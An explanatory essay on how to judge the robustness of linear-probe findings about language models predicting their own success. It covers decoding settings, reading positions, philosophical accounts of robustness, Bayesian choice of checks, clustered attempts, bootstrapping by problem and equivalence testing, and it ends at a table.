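# Statistical robustness of interpretability findings: what stability across decoding settings and problem groups does and does not establish

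## What a direction finding is, and what can vary

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Many of its results on large language models concern a *direction*, an axis in the space of the model's internal activity along which some property varies, such as whether a statement is true or whether an answer will be correct. Researchers often call such a result robust because it holds when the model writes with more or less randomness, and on both easy and hard problems. The value of that robustness depends partly on how a language model produces text and where in that process researchers take their measurement.

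### From text to a score

A language model works on *tokens*, pieces of text about as long as a short word. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of *layers*. Each layer updates the vector using what the model has computed for earlier tokens. A *hidden state* is the vector at one layer and one token position. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives 32,000 hidden states. Researchers who report a result about "the" hidden state for a maths problem have picked one of these, and a different choice might have given a different result.

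A *direction* is a unit vector $u$ in the same 4,096-dimensional space. Projecting a hidden state $h$ onto it means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the products, which gives a single number, the *score* $s = u \cdot h$. An *attempt* is one generated answer to one problem, including the reasoning. A direction tracks success if successful attempts tend to have higher scores than failed ones.

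Directions usually come from a *probe*, a simple classifier or regression that learns to predict a property from hidden states. The cheapest kind takes the difference of the class means. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, put trivia questions to six open models. For each model they averaged the hidden states that preceded correct answers ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and those that preceded incorrect ones ($\mu_{\text{false}}$). Then they set

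$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. (Subtracting the midpoint shifts every score by the same amount and leaves their order alone.) The method needs little data: 160 questions already gave a usable direction.

The other common route is logistic regression, which models the probability of success as

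$$P(\text{success} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

and looks for the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that make the observed successes and failures most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. Scaled to length one, $w$ is again a direction. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes of this sort, without the offset, to predict whether a model would solve maths and coding problems.

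A difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions. The difference of means doesn't account for how the numbers in a hidden state vary together, while logistic regression can put weight on a number that is useless by itself if it helps cancel noise in another. Even two equally good directions can be far apart. If two of the 4,096 numbers were always equal, the direction along the first would give the same scores as the direction along the second, even though the two directions are at right angles.

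Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, sorted a model's mistakes on medical exam questions into three kinds, using either mean-difference vectors or probe weights. The two methods were about equally accurate, at 51.5% and 51.2% against a chance level of 33.3%. But the cosine between the two sets of vectors was only 0.23 to 0.54, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. So a probe's accuracy does not identify a single direction, let alone one that the model's behaviour depends on.

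### How well a score separates successes from failures

The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

Suppose three successful attempts score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and two failed attempts score 0.9 and −0.5. This gives 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of a success and a failure. The success scores higher in every pair except 0.3 and 0.9, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the lowest-scoring success had also scored 0.9, that pair would be a tie, which counts as half, and the AUROC would be 5.5/6, or about 0.92.

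The formula uses only the order of the scores, so doubling them all does not change the result. It needs no cut-off above which a score counts as a prediction of success. It also doesn't account for which problem each attempt belongs to, so it treats five attempts at one problem the same as one attempt at each of five problems.

### How the model chooses its words

At each step, the model converts the last layer's hidden state at the newest position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A *decoding setting* is the rule for choosing the next token from these logits. The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

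*Greedy* decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. *Temperature* sampling draws at random instead, from probabilities given by the softmax formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at $T = 1$ are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $T = 0.5$ the first token's share rises to 0.87, and at $T = 2$ it falls to 0.51. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the rule approaches greedy choice as $T$ goes to zero and a uniform draw from the whole vocabulary as $T$ grows without limit.

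*Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and samples from that set. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it because tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens together have enough probability to derail a text. With $p = 0.9$ and $T = 1$, the toy example keeps its first two tokens, with rescaled probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. Researchers often combine top-p with a temperature.

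*Majority vote* selects the most frequent final answer from several attempts by the model at a problem. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed this procedure under the name self-consistency. Success is judged for the whole batch of attempts, so each problem gets one label, whereas sampling gives one label per attempt.

The decoding setting can change the labels substantially. In *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 73.3% of a set of maths problems at temperature 0.6 and 61.7% under greedy decoding. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 31.5% and 12.7%, respectively. Under greedy decoding, these models often got stuck in loops or hit the length limit, so some attempts labelled as failures never reached an answer.

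### What fixes a hidden state

None of these rules directly changes the hidden states. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that temperature is applied after the final layer, when the hidden state already exists. Information in these models flows only from left to right. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) explains that one pass through the model therefore gives one vector per position at the last layer, which depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. The same is true at every other layer.

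For a given model, the tokens processed so far determine the hidden state, apart from numerical noise. The state at the end of the prompt is the same at temperature 0.3 as at temperature 1.0, because the model has not yet sampled a token. Later states differ between decoding settings only if the sampled text differs. Researchers can therefore generate attempts first and collect the hidden states afterwards by running the finished text through the model again, as Liu did for 12,000 answers.

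Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for practically all parameter settings that ordinary training can reach, two different prompts give different hidden states at their last token. In principle, that single vector therefore identifies the entire prompt, including its length, wording and topic. A probe for success could use any of these properties, although the theorem does not guarantee that any one of them can be read along a single direction.

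Numerical noise that barely changes the hidden state can still change the label. This noise comes from rounding, which depends on the number format and the order of additions. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran models greedily in two common 16-bit formats and found slight errors in the hidden states on every prompt. The errors mattered only where the top two tokens were nearly tied, but one changed token alters the text that follows, and across their tests between 49% and 100% of prompts ended with different outputs. On one model, 19% of problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, switched between right and wrong.

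Greedy outputs can vary even when the format stays the same. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a thousand runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different completions, all identical for the first 102 tokens. They differed because the server processed varying numbers of requests together, which changed the order of the sums. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on accuracy across twelve combinations of graphics card type, card count and batch size. A reasoning model's greedy accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, a contest set of only 30 problems, and about 1 point on a set of 500. With 32-bit arithmetic, the spread almost vanished. A problem's greedy label can therefore depend on the hardware and batch size, even though the end-of-prompt state barely changes.

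### Where to read

Since the tokens so far determine the state, the reading position decides what a score can possibly reflect.

A score read at the *end of the prompt* can reflect only the problem and its phrasing, so all attempts at one problem share it, even when some succeed and others fail. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read the score at the last token of the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues searched over the last few tokens of the prompt, where a chat model's template marks the start of the answer, and used a validation set to choose the layer and the exact token. For one 7-billion-parameter maths model and one benchmark, they chose layer 21.

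A reading taken *during the attempt* also reflects what the model has written so far, including false starts and intermediate results. Comparing attempts of different lengths requires a rule for where to take the reading. A reading after 200 tokens uses only what exists at that point, while the halfway point can't be located until the attempt's full length is known.

A score taken at the *end of the attempt* assesses a finished answer, so "predicts" has a weaker meaning there. The score can also depend on the attempt's length and on whether it broke off early. Liu compared the two positions at distinguishing two types of failure and reported 54.4% accuracy from the end of the prompt and 71.6% from the end of the answer. The gap is probably smaller than that, because chance was 50% for the first figure, while always guessing the more common type would have scored 66.7% on the second. The second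 probe's accuracy averaged over the two classes was 62.3%.

### A running example and three claims

A hypothetical team reports a direction for success in mathematics, which it found by fitting a logistic regression to the hidden state at the end of the prompt, at one middle layer. The team then has the model attempt 500 new problems ten times at each of three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for a total of 15,000 attempts. The AUROC is close to 0.80 at every temperature. It is also similar across easy, medium and hard *problem groups*, which are subsets of problems defined by difficulty, topic or source (statisticians call them strata). The team concludes that the model has a robust internal sense of whether it will succeed.

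Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes predicted a small maths model's success with an AUROC of 0.84 under greedy decoding and 0.76 for a majority vote of five, averaged over several benchmarks. The researchers describe the probes as stable across sampling temperatures.

The imaginary team's conclusion treats three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The first is that success is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can predict it from the hidden states on problems like those it was trained on. The AUROC of 0.80 is direct evidence for this.

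A direction is *transferable* if the same vector, without refitting, predicts success on new data. A direction can fail to transfer even when success is decodable on the new data. The trivia directions of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reached AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 on held-out trivia and did well on questions about cities, but reached only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K. Directions fitted to GSM8K itself did better there, which suggests that success on the maths problems was decodable but the trivia directions were the wrong ones for decoding it.

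The most ambitious claim is that the model *uses* the direction, meaning that its behaviour depends on it. Researchers test this by changing hidden states while the model runs, and the results can be hard to interpret. Liu tried 29 variants of *steering*, which adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden states, and none reliably raised accuracy on the medical questions. *Erasure*, which removes the component along a direction, lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The model may need that direction to reason well, or it may only need other directions that overlap with it, and Liu's data are not enough to tell which.

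## Stating the claim and the explanations it must beat

The imaginary team concluded that its model has a robust internal sense of whether it will succeed. Nobody can test this claim as written because it omits the layer, the kind of problem and the comparison behind the AUROC of 0.80. Almost any later result could be read as supporting it. Before running another check, the team should write down exactly what it claims, for which cases, and what else could have produced the same numbers.

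### The claim and its scope

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting from the *estimand*, the quantity that would answer the question if researchers could compute it exactly. The team could use the AUROC over all pairs of a successful and a failed attempt, or only over such pairs from the same problem. The team computed the first, but a "sense of whether it will succeed" sounds more like the second.

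With the direction as it stands, the second isn't worth computing. All thirty attempts at a problem share one end-of-prompt score, so every pair within a problem is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The team can keep its reading position and claim only that the score forecasts which problems this model tends to solve. Or it can read the score later and claim something about individual attempts. Suppose it does the latter: it refits the direction on hidden states taken after 200 tokens of each attempt, and again gets an AUROC near 0.80 at every temperature. A testable claim might then be:

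> In this model, the score at layer 16 after 200 tokens is higher for attempts that later succeed than for attempts at the same problem that later fail. The claim covers English-language competition problems at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0. An AUROC below 0.55 within problems would count against it.

The choice of claim also determines which rival explanations matter. If the claim is about problems, the score should track how difficult each problem is for this model, so difficulty is not a rival explanation. Difficulty is the obvious rival when the claim is about attempts, because hard problems produce more failures. A direction that encodes only how hard a problem looks would therefore separate successes from failures across problems while containing no information about the individual attempt.

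Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging interpretability claims, lists "scope honesty" among its criteria. According to its *Case Study* of probing, researchers often report that a model represents a property when they have shown only that a linear probe can decode it from one layer on one dataset. For instance, a probe for the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure may be detecting the sentence's length, which correlates with depth.

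### When agreement counts as evidence

The philosophical debate about robustness began in population biology. Ecologists' models contain simplifications known to be false, so it is hard to tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) proposed deriving the result from several models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently. Levins called a result that all the models produce a robust theorem, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies."

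Levins's example of a robust theorem was that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. One model had two distinct environments and another had a continuous range. Both ignored genetics, so Levins added a third model with a gene in two variants, and the result still held. He contrasted this with a theorem he called fragile, that fast-growing species have smaller average populations. Two models implied it, but both assumed that a high growth rate also speeds up a population's decline from above its sustainable level, which may not be true. Adding a predation term to one of them could reverse the result.

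Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea from models to measurements and experiments. He argued that researchers should vary the means of detection, look for what stays the same, find where it stops holding, and explain why. This is appealing partly because several independent methods are less likely to all mislead than any one of them is. If each of $m$ independent methods misleads with probability $p_0$, all of them mislead with probability $p_0^m$, which is 0.008 for three methods with $p_0 = 0.2$.

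The calculation is invalid if the methods can fail for the same reason. Wimsatt called agreement that comes from shared flaws pseudorobustness, and gave an example. Almost all of twelve mathematical models of group selection (natural selection acting on groups rather than individuals) implied that it should rarely matter. The biologist Wade then found strong effects in experiments on flour beetles. Wade re-examined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which weakened group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five.

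The team's three temperatures look more like those twelve models than like three independent instruments, because the language model, the 500 problems and the direction are the same each time. If difficulty produces an AUROC of 0.80 at temperature 0.3, it will very probably also do so at 0.7 and 1.0. The chance that all three results are misleading is therefore much closer to 0.2 than to 0.008.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, generalized the objection. If researchers know that one of the models is true, a result that all of them imply must be true. If they know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true, agreement among the models doesn't prove the result. The models also can't be independent, because Levins's recipe requires them to share an assumption. Orzack and Sober concluded that robustness "lacks proper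 definition", as quoted by Bycroft (2010) in *Going Outside the Model*.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that the shared part is the point. Let $C$ be the common core of the models, $V_1, V_2, \dots$ the parts that vary, and $R$ the result. If $C$ implies $R$ in combination with each $V_i$, then

$$C \wedge (V_1 \vee V_2 \vee V_3 \vee \dots) \Rightarrow R.$$

$C$ alone implies $R$ if the $V_i$ cover every admissible alternative. Otherwise, a wider range of $V_i$ still gives more confidence that $C$ alone implies $R$.

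This is a reasonable answer for a biologist who wants to know what follows from $C$. In the team's experiment, the temperatures are the varying parts, and the core consists of the model, the direction, and 500 problems that differ in difficulty. A stable AUROC suggests that its cause lies somewhere in that core, but this doesn't distinguish the claim from the difficulty explanation, because the cause would be in the core under either one.

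Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that a new check matters when it rules out an explanation that earlier checks left open, and that independence is the wrong standard. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw grains of one kind of pollen jiggling in water. He found the same motion with other pollens, so the unusual shape of the first kind was not the cause. He then found it with powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. These experiments were far from independent, since a fault in how Brown suspended the particles could have spoiled all of them, but each was still worth doing because it eliminated another explanation.

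Schupbach calls a check *explanatorily discriminating* when the claim would strongly explain getting the result and a particular rival would strongly explain not getting it. By this standard, a temperature sweep is a good check on whether the finding is an artefact of one decoding setting, but it does not check whether problem difficulty explains the finding.

A check that can distinguish a claim from rival explanations can also produce evidence against the claim. Early electron micrographs showed bag-shaped structures in bacteria, called mesosomes. Biologists concluded that mesosomes were artefacts after finding that whether they appeared depended on how the sample had been prepared. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, count the failure to establish robustness among the method's useful outcomes.

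Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account fits experiments such as Brown's but fails for many cases of agreement among mathematical models. This criticism doesn't apply to the team's checks, which are experiments on the language model itself, not on a stand-in for another system. But one of Harris's illustrations does apply. A detective questions a room of people who have all committed to the same answer, whether or not they saw the murder, so the answers after the first add nothing. The team's original end-of-prompt scores were similar, because changing the temperature could change only the successes and failures, not the scores.

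Another of her examples shows that agreement can be evidence without meeting Schupbach's conditions. A detective knows that exactly one person in the room saw the murder, but not which one. If everybody names the same suspect without colluding, the detective should become more confident that the suspect is guilty, even though only one of them can have seen the murder. Schupbach's standard is therefore better as a guide to choosing checks than as a complete theory of when agreement is evidence.

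The temperature sweep is still useful. In *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, Staley (2004) distinguishes the strength of evidence, meaning how strongly data support a hypothesis, from its security, meaning how well that support survives if a background assumption turns out to be false. The team can use the sweep to answer a critic who suspects that temperature 0.7 was a special case. This makes its evidence more secure but doesn't strengthen it against the explanation based on difficulty.

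### Which check can expose which rival

The table below applies Schupbach's standard to five rivals. "Yes" means the rival predicts a bad result on the check. "Partly" means it does so only in some versions or under extra conditions. A dash means the check does little or nothing to distinguish the rival from the claim.

| Rival explanation | Other decoding settings | Groups by difficulty | Attempts at one problem | Matched length and format | New problems, layer fixed beforehand | Changing the hidden states |
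|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact of one decoding setting | yes | – | partly | partly | – | – |
| Problem difficulty | – | partly | yes | – | – | – |
| Length or format | – | – | partly | yes | partly | – |
| Chance selection of a layer | – | – | partly | – | yes | partly |
| Information present but unused | – | – | – | – | – | yes |

Varying the decoding setting exposes only one rival explanation. Greedy decoding sends some models into loops, and a direction could score well just by picking out the problems where that happens. Matching attempts on length would also catch that version, since looping attempts are long.

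Grouping problems by difficulty only partly controls for difficulty, because some problems in a "hard" group are still much harder than others. Comparing attempts at the same problem removes those differences completely, along with differences in the prompt's topic, length and format. It doesn't remove differences in the length of the attempts, and it can reveal a decoding artefact only if the attempts come from a setting that the team didn't use to fit the direction.

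Chance selection arises when a team tries all 32 layers of a model and reports the best one. Some of that layer's lead is probably luck with the particular problems tested, and much of that luck carries over when the team reruns the same problems at another temperature. A layer that was lucky in comparisons across problems is less likely to do well in comparisons within each problem, but the clean remedy is to test it on new problems.

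Unlike the others, the explanation in the last row challenges only the claim that the model uses the direction. It is compatible with the weaker claim that success is decodable. Mechanistic Validity compares a direction that predicts success but that the model doesn't use to a drug that binds to a receptor and does nothing for the patient. Checks that only read hidden states can't detect this problem, however many problem sets they cover. Joshi and colleagues use the term *equivalence class* for a set of hypotheses that the available interactions can't separate. Their example is two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. For hidden states, an intervention such as steering or erasure plays the role of the magnet.

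### What each check is worth

Bayes' theorem puts rough numbers on this. For hypotheses $H_1, H_2, \dots$ that exclude one another and cover all the possibilities, a result $E$ changes their probabilities to

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}.$$

Suppose the team considers three hypotheses: the score tracks the individual attempt's chance of success (the claim), it tracks only the problem's difficulty, or it is an artefact of one decoding setting. Treating these as mutually exclusive simplifies the arithmetic, but a score could track both difficulty and the individual attempt's chance of success. Schupbach allows for compatible rivals of this kind, which compete because accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain.

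The team starts with a probability of 0.3 that the claim is true, 0.4 that difficulty explains the score, and 0.3 that the score is an artefact. It expects stability across temperatures with probability 0.9 if the claim is true or difficulty explains the score, and 0.2 if the score is an artefact. The second check compares attempts at the same problem, at a temperature the team didn't use for fitting. The team expects a positive result with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.05 otherwise.

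| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of stability | After stability | Probability of a positive within-problem result | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Difficulty only | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Decoding artefact | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

For the first update, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.27, 0.36 and 0.06, which sum to 0.69. Dividing each by the sum gives the values in the fourth column. The claim has gained 9 percentage points and difficulty 12, but their ratio is still 3 to 4, and testing more temperatures won't change it. Even if more temperatures ruled out the artefact entirely, the claim's probability would rise only to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

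Schupbach measures how well a hypothesis $h$ explains a result $e$ by

$$\mathcal{E}(e,h) = \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h \mid \neg e)}{P(h \mid e) + P(h \mid \neg e)},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. For stability across temperatures, it is 0.60 for the claim, 0.60 for difficulty and −0.80 for the artefact. The claim and the difficulty rival explain the stable AUROC equally well, so the result gives no reason to prefer either.

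The within-problem comparison raises the ratio of the claim's probability to that of the difficulty explanation from 3:4 to 12:1. A negative result would have lowered the claim's probability from 0.39 to about 0.12. If the team had run this check first, a positive result would have raised the claim's probability from 0.30 to 0.87, and the temperature sweep would then have added only 0.04.

All these inputs are invented, and a critic could reasonably choose others. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the two checks are independent given each hypothesis. The 3 to 4 ratio depends less on these assumptions, because a result that two hypotheses predict equally well doesn't change the odds between them, whatever the priors.

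### Explanations that nobody has listed

One objection is that neither three hypotheses nor five cover all the possibilities. Brown, for example, ruled out one explanation after another without arriving at the right one, the agitation of the liquid's molecules.

Schupbach's derivation makes room for this with a catch-all hypothesis $C$, which stands for everything unlisted. Let $H$ be the claim, $H'$ the rival that a new result $R$ eliminates, and $E$ the earlier results. If $H$ makes $R$ almost certain and $H'$ makes it almost impossible, then

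$$\frac{P(H \mid E, R)}{P(H \mid E)} \approx \frac{P(H)P(E \mid H) + P(H')P(E \mid H') + P(C)P(E \mid C)}{P(H)P(E \mid H) + P(C)P(E, R \mid C)}.$$

The numerator is larger than the denominator, because the denominator no longer includes the term for $H'$ and $P(E, R \mid C)$ can't exceed $P(E \mid C)$. So eliminating a rival supports the claim even when the list of rivals is incomplete, and more so if the rival was plausible and fitted the earlier evidence well.

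Suppose the team reserves a probability of 0.10 for unlisted explanations and scales its three priors down to 0.27, 0.36 and 0.27. If the unlisted explanations predict both results as well as the claim does, the claim's final probability is about 0.68 instead of 0.91, and that of the unlisted explanations rises to 0.25. Further checks of the same sort could never raise the claim's probability above 0.73. The 12 to 1 ratio between claim and difficulty stays the same, since it depends only on those two hypotheses. The team can therefore say with some confidence that the claim is more probable than difficulty, but should be more careful about saying that the claim is true.

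The objection is strongest when it names a specific alternative explanation. For the team's direction, one candidate is visible hesitation. An attempt that is going wrong may already contain phrases like "wait" or "let me check that" within its first 200 tokens, and the score may track those phrases. This would produce both stability across temperatures and a positive within-problem result, so the team's two checks can't rule it out. The team could test for it by training a classifier on only the text of those 200 tokens and checking whether the hidden state predicts success better than the classifier does.

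## How many independent observations there are

The team's 15,000 attempts come from only 500 problems. Thirty attempts at one problem are less informative than one attempt at each of thirty problems, so the team has less data for these checks than 15,000 independent attempts would provide. The team has to account for this when it plans the sample, splits the data and calculates uncertainty.

### What repeated attempts are worth

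A model that has failed a problem nine times will probably fail it the tenth time too. The *intraclass correlation* $\rho$ measures how similar attempts at the same problem are. It is the share of a measurement's variance that lies between problems rather than between attempts at the same problem. If $\rho = 1$, all attempts at a problem give the same value, and if $\rho = 0$, they differ as much as attempts at different problems do.

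Let a single attempt have variance $\sigma^2$. The sum of $m$ attempts at one problem then has $m$ variance terms and $m(m-1)$ covariance terms of size $\rho\sigma^2$, so the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes it from the survey statistician Kish. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative.

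Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measured directness, the distance between an attempt's first and last hidden states divided by the length of the path between them. For a reasoning model that tried each programming problem 30 times, they estimated that $\rho$ for directness was 0.80. With that $\rho$, ten attempts at each of 200 problems would have a design effect of $1 + 9 \times 0.8 = 8.2$, so the 2,000 attempts would be equivalent to about 244 independent ones. More attempts per problem would add little, because the effective number can never exceed 200/0.8 = 250. With the same $\rho$, the study's 15,000 attempts would be equivalent to about 620 independent ones.

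Other measurements cluster less. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which the success rates of different problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Differences between problems contribute a variance of 1/12 and chance within problems contributes 1/6, so $\rho$ is 1/3 and the 2,000 attempts carry as much information as 500 independent ones. The formula is only approximate for an AUROC, which isn't a simple average, and the relevant $\rho$ depends on how both the scores and the outcomes cluster. If the score ranked the problems in this example perfectly, $\rho$ would be 1/7 and the attempts would be equivalent to about 875 independent ones. The design effect is therefore good for rough planning, but the team should calculate its final uncertainty from the data.

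The correction can be large. Miller examined a test of 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points for a model's average score. Treating the ten versions of each problem as a cluster raised it to 1.62. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for clusters tripled the standard error.

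A fixed number of attempts estimates an average over problems most precisely when each attempt is at a different problem. But the team's revised claim compares successes and failures at the same problem, so it needs problems with both outcomes. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two attempts per problem produce both outcomes for a third of the problems, and ten attempts do so for 82%. Ten attempts per problem is therefore reasonable, and beyond that, adding new problems usually helps more than adding attempts.

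Greedy decoding doesn't avoid this. It removes most of the variation between attempts, but Miller shows that it can turn that into variation between problems. In his example, a problem that the model solves 60% of the time becomes one that it always solves, and the average score is exactly as noisy as with one sampled attempt per problem.

### Splitting and resampling by problem

All attempts at a problem must go on the same side of the split between training and test data. The team's original probe read a vector of 4,096 numbers at the end of the prompt, and there were only a few hundred different problems. With more numbers than problems, a linear probe can usually give each training problem any score, so it can memorize success rates without learning anything general. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a probe that had done only this would reach an AUROC of 5/6, or about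 0.83, on new attempts at the same problems, but would do no better than chance on new problems. An AUROC of 0.80 from a random split of attempts would therefore be very little evidence that the probe had learned anything general.

Researchers who probe for correctness guard against this. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports keeping all data from each question in a single cross-validation fold, and Gjølbye and colleagues averaged hidden states over attempts at each problem, so their sample size was the number of problems. The same applies to other repeated units. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave models the same patients' records under many instructions and kept each patient in a single fold. Maths problems that come from one template, or versions of one problem in two languages, should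 also stay in the same fold.

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, and here it should resample problems. The team draws 500 problems at random from its 500, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the AUROC over all attempts at the drawn problems, then repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate 95% confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, implements this kind of resampling and gives repeated attempts at one question as an example of a cluster.

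To compare two temperatures, the team should compute both AUROCs on each resample and record the difference. The two results share their problems, so part of the noise cancels:

$$SE_{A-B}^2 = SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two estimates. If each has a standard error of 0.02 and $r$ is 0.8, the difference has a standard error of 0.013, compared with 0.028 if the team ignored the pairing. Easy and hard problem groups contain different problems, so comparisons between them don't get this benefit.

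A bootstrap that keeps the direction fixed leaves out the uncertainty from fitting it. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's correct answer to a maths problem would survive a rewording. When they refitted the probe on random sets of 125 training problems, its AUROC averaged 0.815 with a standard deviation of 0.082. To include this uncertainty, the team would also have to refit the direction on resampled training problems.

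Resampling can't make up for having very few problems. According to *GYROval*, the usual standard errors for clustered data need about 50 clusters, and with only 11 to 20, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against confidence intervals based on the normal approximation when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and finds that clustered versions fail too.

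### What a small group can show

Dividing the problems into groups makes each estimate noisier. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a standard error for an AUROC of $A$ based on $n_s$ successes and $n_f$ failures:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_s-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_f-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_s n_f}}.$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random successes both score higher than a random failure, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random success scores higher than two random failures. Common approximations are $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$.

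For 50 successes, 50 failures and an AUROC of 0.75, $Q_1$ is 0.600 and $Q_2$ is 0.643, which gives a standard error of 0.049. The difference between the AUROCs of two such groups has a standard error of $0.049 \times \sqrt{2} = 0.069$. A conventional test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 standard errors (80% *power*). For the test to have that power, the groups' AUROCs would have to differ by about 0.19, for example 0.65 and 0.84.

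This also assumes that the 100 attempts in each group are independent. If each group instead consisted of ten attempts at each of ten problems, and $\rho$ were 1/3, the design effect would be 4 and each standard error would double to about 0.10.

With this much noise, a score can easily be statistically significant in one group and not in another when nothing differs between them. Suppose the AUROC is 0.62 on easy problems and 0.56 on hard ones, again with 50 successes and 50 failures each. The first is about 2.1 standard errors above chance and the second only 1.0. But the difference between them is 0.06 with a standard error of 0.08, so there is almost no evidence that the groups differ. Reporting that the direction works on easy problems but not on hard ones would be the mistake that Gelman and Stern (2006) describe in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not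 itself statistically significant*.

The same problem arises with p-values far from the threshold. A post on Gelman's blog, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), compares two identical experiments with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would ignore the first and trust the second, but the two estimates differ by only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference. To claim that the groups differ, the team has to test the difference itself.

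The opposite mistake matters more for claims of robustness. A team that finds no significant difference between groups may conclude that its finding is stable, although the test might have missed a large difference. Ishraq and colleagues say their own negative results put only loose limits on the true effects, because most of their tests had only 14% to 53% power for effects of the size they observed.

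An *equivalence test* can support a claim of stability. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the most common version, the two one-sided tests. Researchers choose a margin $\Delta$, the smallest difference that would matter. They then test whether the data rule out a difference above $\Delta$ and one below $-\Delta$, each at the 5% level. They may claim equivalence if both tests succeed, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

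The next table shows what two groups of different sizes could establish if both AUROCs were about 0.75 and all attempts were independent.

| Successes and failures in each group | Standard error of each AUROC | Difference detectable with 80% power | 90% interval if the observed difference is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.049 | 0.19 | ±0.11 |
| 200 and 200 | 0.024 | 0.10 | ±0.06 |
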